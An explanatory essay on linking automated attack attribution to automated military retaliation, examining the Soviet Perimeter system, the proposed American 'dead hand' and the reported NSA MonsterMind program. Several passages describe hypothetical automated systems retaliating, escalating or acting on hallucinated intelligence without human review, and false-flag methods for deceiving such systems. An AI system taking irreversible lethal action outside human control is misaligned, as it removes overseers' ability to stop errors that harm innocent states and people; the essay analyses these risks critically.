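# Automated attribution coupled to automated military response

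## From detecting an attack to striking back: the steps and who takes them

Attribution means tracing an attack from the machine used to the person, group or state responsible. Analysts have usually taken days or months to do this, and political leaders have then decided how to respond. Software can now do part of this work. Attribution is automated when software combines the evidence and identifies the likely culprit, and response is automated when software starts an action against an attacker without a fresh human decision. A state that couples the two lets an automated attribution trigger retaliation, and risks going to war if that attribution is wrong.

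In a hypothetical incident, a naval drone belonging to state A explodes at night in a busy strait. Within eight seconds, A's software combines radar tracks, sonar, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic into one assessment (a technique called sensor fusion) and attributes the explosion to state B with 93 per cent confidence. A missile battery on A's coast already has the position of a nearby patrol ship belonging to B.

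### Four decisions, three errors

Responding to a suspected attack involves four decisions. The first is whether there was an attack at all, since a damaged drone may have hit a mine left over from an earlier war, or its battery may have caught fire. If there was an attack, the second is who did it. The third is which response fits, such as a protest, jamming or a missile. The fourth, called release, is whether to carry out that response. Release is separate from the choice of response because a navy can plan a strike and hold it for a week.

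Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) come close to this division in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*. They write that a state under armed attack will want to know who attacked it, whether it needs to use force in reply and how much force would be proportionate. But their list of what the programmers of an automated cyber defence must do covers only classifying the incoming operation (as an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful intervention), starting a matching response and keeping that response within the law. It omits identifying the attacker, perhaps because they took that step as implied. The step is also easy to skip, because tracing an intrusion to a server can seem to identify the attacker.

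Some of these decisions suit machines better than others. Deeks and colleagues think software can detect a live cyberattack fairly easily because the attack produces a measurable pattern in network traffic. They think proportionality is harder, because someone has to weigh the overall harm to the other state against the aims of the defence. The range of possible responses is also wide. Participants in a workshop for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* ranked responses to an imagined drone attack in the Baltic region, and they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to kinetic strikes. This was only one workshop, and the participants were not under real attack, but software connected to a missile battery can offer only the kinetic strike.

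Three kinds of error can occur before anyone chooses a response. In a false alarm, A mistakes something else, such as the battery fire, for an attack. In a detection failure, A misses a real attack, for example by writing the drone off as an accident. In a misidentification, A detects a real attack but blames the wrong party. An enemy can cause this deliberately with a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work.

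Even highly accurate detection software can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a fleet loses 1,000 drones, five of them to enemies. Software that catches all five and mistakes only 1 per cent of the other 995 losses for attacks will raise about ten false alarms, so about two in three of its alarms will be wrong. These errors occur before any attempt to identify the attacker.

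The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report them as a confirmed strike. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. Petrov faced only the first of the four decisions. The alarm already identified the supposed attacker, since the satellites watched American missile fields. When a drone blows up in a busy strait or a power grid fails, the event itself does not show who caused it.

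### Stopping a weapon and punishing its sender

A ship's crew does not need to know who fired an incoming missile before shooting it down, because the missile is dangerous whoever sent it. Automatic guns such as the American Phalanx shoot at the missile itself. The Department of Defense wrote its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons with this sort of case in mind. It allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, though never people, in local defence against attacks too fast or too numerous to counter manually. The weapons could defend only installations or vehicles with people in them. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's 2023 revision also exempted from senior review some weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, so long as they fire at equipment.

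Retaliation does need a culprit. A counterstrike on the wrong state is simply a new attack, on a party that had done nothing.

Some actions fall in between, such as disabling a launcher or server before it fires again. Identifying the machine may not be enough for this, because it may be in a third country whose government does not know that anyone is using it for an attack. In that case, the defender strikes a bystander even if all its technical evidence is correct.

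### What counts as the culprit

An attack can be attributed at several levels: the machine (a launcher, a ship, a server), the operator who used it, the organisation the operator works for, and the state that gave the order, if one did. Radar data can identify the machine in seconds but may never show which state, if any, gave the order. So when the fusion software attributes the attack to B with 93 per cent confidence, it matters a great deal whether that figure means that one of B's ships fired, that a crew under naval command fired, or that B's government wanted the attack.

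Under international law, the step from identifying the attacker to holding a state responsible is much easier when the attacker is a state organ than when it is a militia. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sets out the relevant rules from the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as a navy, is the conduct of the state. Once A knows that B's navy fired, it can hold B responsible even if the captain acted without orders, though the lack of orders ought to change what A does next. If a militia fired, Article 8 applies, and A has to show that B directed or controlled the operation. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, holding that financing, organising and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning its operation were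 not enough.

This is a problem for automated attribution, because software could establish that B paid for the missile, supplied it and picked the target without proving, by the court's standard, that the attack was B's. That proof also requires a fact about a relationship between people, which better sensors may not detect. Using an autonomous weapon does not change this, as Nayak and colleagues point out, because neither article depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act.

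### Where the human stands

A human is in the loop when a person must approve the action, on the loop when a person can only interrupt it, and out of the loop when nobody takes part after the system is switched on. In the strait, an officer must press a button to fire in the first case and has twenty seconds to press a button that cancels in the second, while in the third the system fires without the officer.

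Each of these positions applies to a single step, not to the whole system. A may keep an officer in the loop for weapons release but have nobody check the attribution. The officer then approves a strike on B without being able to find out whether B was the attacker, and A's government can still truthfully say that a human made the final decision.

Official language does not always distinguish weapons that have a human supervisor from those that don't. The revised Pentagon directive's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers both, since it includes any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous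 weapons" means.

Leaders can also decide in advance through pre-delegation, which authorizes subordinates to use force under stated conditions. A's president might tell the fleet commander in spring that if someone sinks one of A's vessels, and the commander is sure it was B, the commander may sink the ship that did it. In autumn, the commander still has to judge whether a confusing incident at sea meets those conditions, and can hold back, as Petrov did. If A writes the same conditions into software instead, no human makes any further decision after the president's in spring.

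Programmers can build in limits, and Deeks and colleagues recommend several, such as allowing only a narrow range of actions or alerting a human under certain conditions. They also acknowledge that someone has to translate terms that lawyers still dispute, like "necessity", into yes-or-no branches in code, and that algorithms sometimes behave unpredictably when they interact with other algorithms.

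### Why a government might join the steps anyway

Some attacks happen too quickly for a cabinet to meet and decide on a response. Deeks and colleagues accept that human involvement in cyber operations may be impossible, at least in certain respects. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure to automate. A British defence official, arguing for looser rules on who chooses targets, told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

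A second motive is fear of being unable to retaliate at all. An enemy's first strike might kill the leadership or cut its communications, and this worry led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, its system for nuclear retaliation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which commanders expect a surprise attack too fast for their procedures, so they gradually give machines control of retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that everyone automated less, but they do not trust the other side to do so.

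Automated retaliation may also deter an enemy who is sure of being hit back. But this works only if the enemy expects to be caught, and Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI may make confident attribution impossible, through weapons that are hard to trace and disinformation that hides the perpetrator. That gives a government as much reason to keep attribution software from launching strikes as to buy better software.

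The argument from speed is the most common of these, and much of its force comes from interception, where a defender has only seconds to stop a missile. Retaliation can wait a week if the victim still has the means to carry it out. The serious case for fast retaliation is therefore limited to attacks that would destroy the victim's means or authority to respond, and attacks that continue until someone disables their source.

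The opposing fear is that an error or a deception could lead to an act of war before anyone has reviewed it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which one system detects an attack that never happened and retaliates, the other side's systems retaliate in turn, and the war is over before humans learn how it began. They compare it with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms amplified one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. The market recovered quickly, but a bombed city would not. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten the rules in their drones to look tough during negotiations, and later cannot loosen them without looking weak.

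These are stories, and no known war has started this way. The deception that Deeks and colleagues describe needs fewer assumptions. An attacker who knows that A's defences respond automatically takes over computers in a third state's critical infrastructure and attacks A from there, so that A's response will do real damage and the third state will feel bound to hit back. Fake chatter, forged recordings and social-media bots supply the supporting evidence. Sensor fusion should help expose the lie by comparing independent sources, but it helps much less when the attacker has planted the same lie in several of them. An officer who sees only the fused result may approve a false one just as quickly as a correct one. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) imagines a partly hallucinated intelligence assessment that a human approves in seconds and a drone swarm then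 acts on.

### What is known to exist

No publicly documented system goes from detecting an attack to striking a named state without a human decision. Press reports in 2014 described MonsterMind, an American project that might eventually have fired back at cyberattacks automatically. Nayak and colleagues examine eleven documented cyber operations attributed to states, but the only defensive AI system among their cases is hypothetical.

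Several announcements in 2026 shifted individual steps toward automation. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine chapter is about the future. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update its directive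 on autonomous weapons, but no new text appears to be public.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still a concept. The project's listed tasks are investment, procurement and organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the project's next deadlines in December. Neither account mentions automated attribution or retaliation.

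Automation has gone further in individual weapons used in the war in Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones, cut off from their operators, found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 and apparently carried no antenna for contact with an operator. But humans had decided who the enemy was long before these drones chose their targets.

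This is only limited reassurance, because states may keep such systems secret. Generous and colleagues say that states would hide any AI breakthrough that gave them an advantage. The same goes for an automatic retaliation system, unless the state wants it to deter an enemy, who would then have to know about it.

Each public case contains only part of the chain, so the way to compare them is to ask the same questions about each. Who or what detected the attack? Who named the culprit, and at which level? Who chose the response, and who released it? How much time did they have? What could a human still have stopped?

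## Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation

Perimeter is the closest any nuclear power is known to have come to automatic retaliation. Soviet engineers began developing it in 1974, and it went on combat duty in 1985. It was designed to send launch orders to Soviet missiles even if an attack had killed everyone authorized to give them. Sensors and automatic radio equipment carried out much of this process. The main dispute is whether a person still had to decide to launch. If so, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation rather than an automated response.

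### Why Soviet leaders wanted it

In *Mad Fiction* (2014), Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, argues that both superpowers were so vulnerable to decapitation, the loss of their leaders or communications in a first strike, that neither could safely wait out an attack before responding. He adds that both governments kept this weakness secret.

From 1981, the KGB's main objective was to detect any enemy preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a secret speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov. National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) published the speech with other documents. They confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of NATO exercises in 1983. The American Pershing II missiles stationed in Western Europe added to the fear. Their flight time to Moscow was six minutes, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating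 the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay that relies heavily on David Hoffman's 2009 history *The Dead Hand*. The missiles arrived years after work on Perimeter began, so they can explain only the urgency of finishing it.

The leaders' age made matters worse. Beudot describes Leonid Brezhnev as terrified of having to order a nuclear strike, and says Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when the military tested Perimeter, was bedridden for most of his time in office.

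Another problem was that in exercises, many officers further down the chain of command tried to call headquarters to confirm a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake. Perimeter bypassed these officers, whose caution was sensible but would have been a serious obstacle to retaliating after headquarters had been destroyed.

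### From activation to launch

Perimeter could not launch anything in normal peacetime. Podvig explains that Soviet missiles were physically unable to execute a launch order until the top political and military leaders had sent a preliminary command. This command opened the channels for a later launch order and authorised a reserve command post to issue that order by itself, subject to conditions. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes what seems to be the same step as a message from the General Staff, the Soviet high command, to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles.

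The first condition after activation was evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which the system looked for with sensors for ground shock, light, air pressure and radiation. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) draws on interviews with Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to build Perimeter. In this account, once the system had detected an attack, it tried to contact the political and military leaders. If nobody answered, authority passed to a crew of officers in an underground concrete bunker. Beudot says there were three officers.

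The crew would then launch command rockets carrying radio transmitters. During a flight of about half an hour, these rockets would broadcast the launch order to the missile fields, and the surviving missiles would fire without any action by their own crews. Blair writes that even missiles mounted on trucks would fire this way. Ignoring the order, as people had done with the mistaken one in the 1970s, would not have prevented a launch.

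On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the transmission chain. The General Staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a command rocket, an SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an unremarkable test of long-range missiles. Blair later reconstructed the events from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system.

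This was good evidence that a rocket could pass on a launch order, but it provided no evidence of how a crew would behave if Moscow had been destroyed.

### Whether the crew had a choice

Blair's 1993 New York Times article called Perimeter a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. The article said that a small team at the radio station would be there only "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", and that the equipment itself would form and transmit the launch order.

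Hoffman and Yarynich describe officers who had a real choice about whether to fire. Hoffman told ABC News that the crew was a "human firewall" with criteria to apply. Soviet leaders had considered and rejected a fully computerised version, which he calls Dead Hand. Yarynich was assigned to get the troubled system working, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which describes it as "partially automatic". He regarded the crew as a last chance to refuse. Beudot quotes him as doubting that they would fire, since there would be little point once half the globe was gone.

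Podvig had already made a stronger claim in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), where he called Perimeter just a communication system with no automatic response. His evidence is a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department in charge of military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would have switched on in a crisis, notifying the adversary that they had done so.

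Belyakov's complaint is the best evidence in this dispute. He wrote it for other officials in the year that Perimeter went on duty, and he would hardly have complained about the neglect of a fully automatic system if the armed forces had just put one into service. The system could still have been changed later. Podvig is also more careful about the crew in his 2025 paper, where he says that the extent of their autonomy is unknown. But he concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system never operated in the automatic mode.

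Some of the disagreement is about names, because writers use "Dead Hand" both for Perimeter and for the version that Soviet leaders turned down. The rest is mostly about how the officers thought about the launch decision. Blair and Hoffman both say that a few people were stationed with the equipment, but a crew that has drilled a checklist for years may treat the final decision as just another step. Hoffman acknowledges this in a passage that Beudot quotes, writing that the crews, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button" once the conditions were met. So Perimeter probably kept a human in the loop, but nobody knows how much difference that human would have made.

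Little is known about Perimeter's present state. In 2009 Hoffman saw signs that Russia had started to shut down parts of the system, while Blair believed that it was essentially unchanged. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces as saying in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and a former commander as saying in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Both commanders had an obvious interest in being believed abroad, and neither statement shows whether a crew still makes the decision.

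Russian doctrine has since changed. Podvig notes that since 2020 it has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before anything has exploded. In 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the basic procedures have stayed the same and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

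### The enemy was assumed

Perimeter could detect a nuclear attack but could not attribute it. Its sensors would register much the same flash, shock wave and radiation whether the warhead came from an American silo, a Chinese silo or the back of a lorry. Laboratories may learn something about a bomb's origin from its debris, but that takes far longer than the crew would have had. Neither Blair nor Podvig describes anyone in the bunker having to identify the attacker. Soviet leaders had in effect decided this beforehand, when they chose the targets. According to Reader Supported News, the remaining missiles would be launched at the United States.

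In 1985 the assumption was fairly reasonable. The United States had by far the largest arsenal aimed at the Soviet Union, and Britain and France were its allies. Soviet leaders would have activated Perimeter only in a crisis, when they knew which country they feared. China was the exception. Beudot lists a sudden Chinese attack among the dangers that Perimeter addressed, but describes no way for the crew to tell a Chinese strike from an American one.

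Soviet officers had already received a false warning of a Chinese attack. On 13 January 1978, while showing a senior party official how the system worked, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran training data through the live computer without telling his superiors. The data showed missiles coming from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, Podvig reports, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

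The Chinese attack was imaginary, but radar can track real missiles, and their paths give officers some idea of who launched them. A sensor that detects only explosions gives no such clue. Perimeter's designers relied on explosions to guard against false alarms, so the crew would be surer that an attack had happened but know less about who launched it.

This danger grows with the number of nuclear powers, now nine. Suppose that Russia and the United States are close to war, that Moscow has activated Perimeter, and that a third state fires one missile at Moscow from a submarine. The explosion kills the leaders and cuts their communications, so a single warhead satisfies both of the remaining conditions. Even a perfect radar track would show only where in the sea the missile was launched, not who launched it. Washington knows that it did not fire, but it may have no way of convincing three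 officers in a bunker. If they follow the checklist, Russia will attack the United States, which had not attacked it, and the surviving American forces will presumably retaliate.

Living leaders might have handled the same attack differently. Podvig writes that the Soviet leadership might not have retaliated against a single launch, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it an accident. They could also have called Washington. Perimeter took over only when everyone who could have made such decisions was dead or unreachable.

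### The American choice: authority for generals

American presidents had the same fear and, starting with Dwight Eisenhower, gave conditional launch authority in advance to senior generals and admirals and to some of middle rank. Blair's 2014 review of a history by Eric Schlosser reports that Schlosser had obtained declassified documents setting out the terms. In 1993 Blair had described the conditions as similar to Perimeter's, notably lost communication with the national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He dated these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed that they were still in effect.

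Such authority can be hard to take back. John F. Kennedy's security advisers thought Eisenhower's arrangements were likely to lead to an unauthorised launch and told him to stop the practice. Kennedy worried about how the Defense Department would react if he overruled a revered general. He neither signed new letters of authority nor revoked Eisenhower's. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt he could order an attack if he lost contact with Kennedy. Communications problems plagued his forces during the crisis, and Blair believes the country came closer to a nuclear strike on Power's orders than anyone realised.

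A general may be able to look at radar tracks or contact other commands, which Perimeter's sensors could not do. But generals also make mistakes, and giving several of them launch authority makes it more likely that one will misjudge a crisis. If ten commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one misjudgement would be almost 10 per cent.

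Blair says that the Soviets rejected pre-delegation because it clashed with their centralised political culture, and that they automated retaliation instead. But if the bunker crew had a real choice, the preliminary command was itself a pre-delegation to a few officers. That delegation lasted only while the system was active, whereas Eisenhower's letters stayed in force until a president revoked them.

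### Three false warnings against Perimeter's conditions

Early-warning systems produced many errors. Beudot, citing Hoffman, puts the American total at more than 100 in eighteen months. Three of the most serious false warnings came in November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, before Perimeter was on duty, and the first two were American. They can still be used to test a system like Perimeter if we imagine that each side already had one. It would have launched only if the leaders had activated it, nuclear explosions had occurred, contact with the leadership had been lost and the crew had been willing to fire.

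On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert. An American version of Perimeter would have stopped at the first condition, because nobody had activated a retaliation system. The next two conditions were also unmet, since nothing had exploded and the president was still reachable.

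A faulty computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980 by putting false counts of incoming missiles on the screens. Bomber crews started their engines. The counts kept changing in ways that did not fit a real attack, and the sensors again showed no launches, so officers judged the warning false. The alarm would have failed the same three conditions.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov judged to be false, came closer to meeting the first of them. According to Podvig, the software reported one launch and then, a few minutes later, several, which it classified as a missile attack. The alarm apparently went up the whole chain to the General Staff automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm any launch. Podvig thinks that commanders higher up would probably have recognised the error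 anyway, because such alarms reached them fairly regularly. In his view, they could at most have sent the preliminary command based on the warning.

But the preliminary command also activated Perimeter, and Podvig says that the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high", since it was not a launch order. So a false alarm could have satisfied the first condition by frightening the leaders into activating the system. It could not have satisfied the second, because there would have been no nuclear explosions and the General Staff would still have been reachable. The danger would then have been an accidental nuclear explosion, or a third party's attack, before anyone switched the system off.

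### Did Perimeter give leaders more time?

Hoffman argues that Perimeter's purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders rather than to deter the United States. A leader who had turned it on could wait, because retaliation would follow if the warning was real and he died. If the warning was "a flock of geese", he would not have started a war. Although Blair spoke of a doomsday machine, he agreed in 2009 that Perimeter made the Russians less likely to launch on a false warning, and said that in a sense it had made everyone safer.

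A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *R* the harm from losing the ability to retaliate and *W* the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching at once looks better than waiting when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the two harms are equal, the leader launches whenever the warning is more likely real than not. If he believes that a system has a chance *q* of retaliating after his death, waiting risks only *p* × (1 − *q*) × *R*. With *q* at 90 per cent and the two harms still equal, he should hold off unless he is about 91 per cent sure that the warning is real. The calculation leaves out a great deal, such as the chance to limit the damage by striking first, but it shows how much the decision depends on the leader's confidence in the system.

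Soviet leaders probably did not have that much confidence. Blair's 2014 essay says that doubts about every means of retaliation, including the doomsday machinery, became so serious that both sides preferred to strike first in a crisis. If so, Perimeter may have reduced the pressure a little without removing it.

Podvig's history suggests another reason for doubt: the Soviets may have been under less pressure to launch quickly in the first place. He says they rejected launch on warning, meaning launch before any enemy warhead has exploded, in favour of absorbing a strike and then retaliating. They planned for heavy losses. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Blair and Beudot, however, write that the Soviet Union did adopt launch on warning. The closer Podvig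 is to the truth, the less Perimeter can have done to prevent a hasty launch. In either case, the leaders seem to have recognised nuclear war as a catastrophe even while they supported preparations for it, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, which bases this conclusion on a 1995 Pentagon-funded study.

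Secrecy also limited the benefit. Soviet officials feared that the Americans would try to disable Perimeter if they knew about it, so they kept it secret. An American planner who believed that a strike on Moscow would prevent retaliation therefore had no reason to change his mind.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, available in full from Air University, that the United States consider an automated response system of its own. They argued that the president might not have time to understand a warning, choose a response and transmit the order before a missile arrived. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Under their proposal, the president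 would decide in advance which response fits which attack, and artificial intelligence would detect the attack, select the matching response and direct the forces.

Lowther and McGiffin also discuss three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence indicates an imminent attack, and weapons placed close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure. They warn that AI's failures "are numerous" and say that their main concern is not to choose among the options. The first alternative is more attractive than they allow, because a president whose missiles and commanders can survive an attack does not need to respond within six minutes.

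Most reactions to the proposal were hostile. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out its resemblance to the Soviet system. Motherboard objected that automation would make it much less likely for someone like Petrov to step in. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found it remarkable that people were still debating AI and nuclear weapons after decades. A more sympathetic reply in War on the Rocks, the magazine that had published the proposal, asked for a better debate than "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, explained that the proposal's provocative title was meant to draw readers to a neglected topic.

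He and McGiffin nevertheless kept "Dead Hand" in the title when they restated their proposal in March 2024. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, is much more specific. After each election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and notify the adversary. Automatic mode would conflict with pledges by the United States and other states to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

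The restatement describes the American plan as similar in purpose to Perimeter, but the plan has more in common with the fully automated system whose neglect Belyakov complained about in 1985. Both proposals had leaders switching the system on in a crisis and telling the adversary. The more important difference from Perimeter is that Perimeter required nuclear explosions before a launch, while the American system in automatic mode would respond to incoming missiles, which is what the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 reported.

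Lowther and McGiffin do propose safeguards. Infrared satellites and long-range radars would both have to confirm a launch. Several algorithms, designed differently so that they would not share the same flaws, would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed. These rules would probably have caught the error of 1983, which began with the satellites alone. They would have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 only if the algorithms took their data directly from the sensors. In those two cases the false data entered the system after the sensors, and algorithms that all read it might well have agreed.

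The plan has no separate step for attribution either. A satellite that detects a missile leaving a silo in a known country provides strong evidence of who fired it, but a launch from a submarine may not. Lowther and McGiffin name Russia, China and North Korea as the threats, so the president would presumably choose a different response for each. They do not explain how the system would identify the attacker, or what it should do if it cannot. Their suggested notice to the adversary makes the problem worse, because it would promise an automatic response to "any strike against the United States". If Washington sent that notice to Moscow during a crisis and a North Korean submarine then fired, the software would have to determine that the attack was not Russian before it selected a response, and no human would check the result.

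## MonsterMind, the automated cyber counterattack reported in 2014

In August 2014 Edward Snowden said that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, was working on software that would respond to cyberattacks automatically, which he called MonsterMind. Snowden was a former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets the year before. Cyberattacks are harder to attribute than nuclear attacks, because almost anyone can launch a cyberattack and most attackers work through other people's computers.

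Edward Snowden described MonsterMind in interviews in Moscow with James Bamford, a journalist writing for Wired. Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014) quotes the main passage. The program would constantly monitor internet traffic for patterns that pointed to a known or suspected foreign attack. When it found one, it would automatically block the traffic from entering the country, which Bamford calls a "kill". Bamford writes that programs of this kind had existed for decades, but that MonsterMind "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

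Zetter (2014) is more cautious about the counterattack in a companion article, *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*. She writes only that Snowden suggested MonsterMind "could one day be designed to return fire". She adds that he did not say what the counterattack would involve. It might have disabled the attacking computer, or only the malicious tools on it.

### A single source

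Everything known about MonsterMind comes from Snowden. The NSA would not respond to Zetter's questions, and she wrote that it was unclear whether the programme existed.

The many news reports that followed can falsely suggest that the story was confirmed. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described a plan, Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) described a system that the NSA "was building", and The Daily Beast's *NSA Bot Can Start Cyberwar Automatically* (2014) described a program that the agency already had. All three relied on the same interviews. SecurityWeek attributed the story to a leaked document and reported that Wired had reviewed some of Snowden's files, but Zetter mentions only what Snowden told Bamford.

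Snowden had seen a lot of secret material, so he was probably describing something real. It could have been anything from a proposal on a slide to a half-finished system, and the counterattack may have been only an idea.

The Pentagon's interest in a similar system makes his account more plausible. Zetter noticed that MonsterMind resembled Plan X, a five-year, $110 million research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Plan X was meant to map the entire internet and let the Pentagon carry out "speed-of-light attacks" using scenarios prepared in advance. The Washington Post had reported two years earlier that such a system could detect a threat and launch a response autonomously. Zetter could not tell whether Plan X and MonsterMind were the same.

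### Blocking an attack and firing back

*Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?*, a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, calls automatic blocking "morally and legally unproblematic" and objects only to the automatic counterattack. This is roughly right, because a defender can block a worm, like an incoming missile, without knowing who sent it. The defender can also lift a mistaken block, though some harm may remain, for instance if the block kept a surgeon from getting a patient's records in time.

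The difference between blocking and counterattacking matters more at the scale of a whole country's internet traffic. If MonsterMind checked a billion connections a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. If it only blocked those connections, most of the people affected would try again, but if it also counterattacked, the United States would attack 1,000 innocent computers a day. The designers would surely demand stronger evidence before a counterattack, but even an error rate of one in a billion would mean one unprovoked attack a day.

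Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, told Zetter that the software might detect attacks using metadata, the records of which machines exchanged traffic and when. He said hundreds or thousands of connections from one place to a single machine may indicate an attack. If the NSA already knows an adversary's attack tools, it may also be able to match the traffic pattern to one of them.

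This could identify the sending machine and perhaps the tool, but not the person using them. Attackers copy, buy and steal one another's tools. Neither Zetter nor the passage from Bamford describes MonsterMind or anyone at the NSA working out who was responsible. Software would have detected the attack, chosen the response and launched it within moments. A human could have switched the system off or changed its rules beforehand, but could not have stopped a particular counterattack.

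Zetter writes that counterattacking after a successful block does more to prevent future attacks than blocking alone, because an attacker can alter the malicious code slightly and get it past the filter next time. But a defender who has blocked the first attempt has some time before the next one, which may be days if the attacker is human. An automated attacker could try again within seconds, and the defender would then have to rely on better blocking while someone investigated.

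### The Russian hospital

Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. He told Bamford that someone in China could make an attack seem to originate in Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

In this example, a false flag leads the United States to blame Russia for an attack launched from China. The counterattack also damages a hospital, which would be wrong even if Russia were guilty. Better attribution would prevent only the first error. A complete map of the internet, like the one Plan X was supposed to produce, might spare the hospital, but the counterattack would still hit something in Russia.

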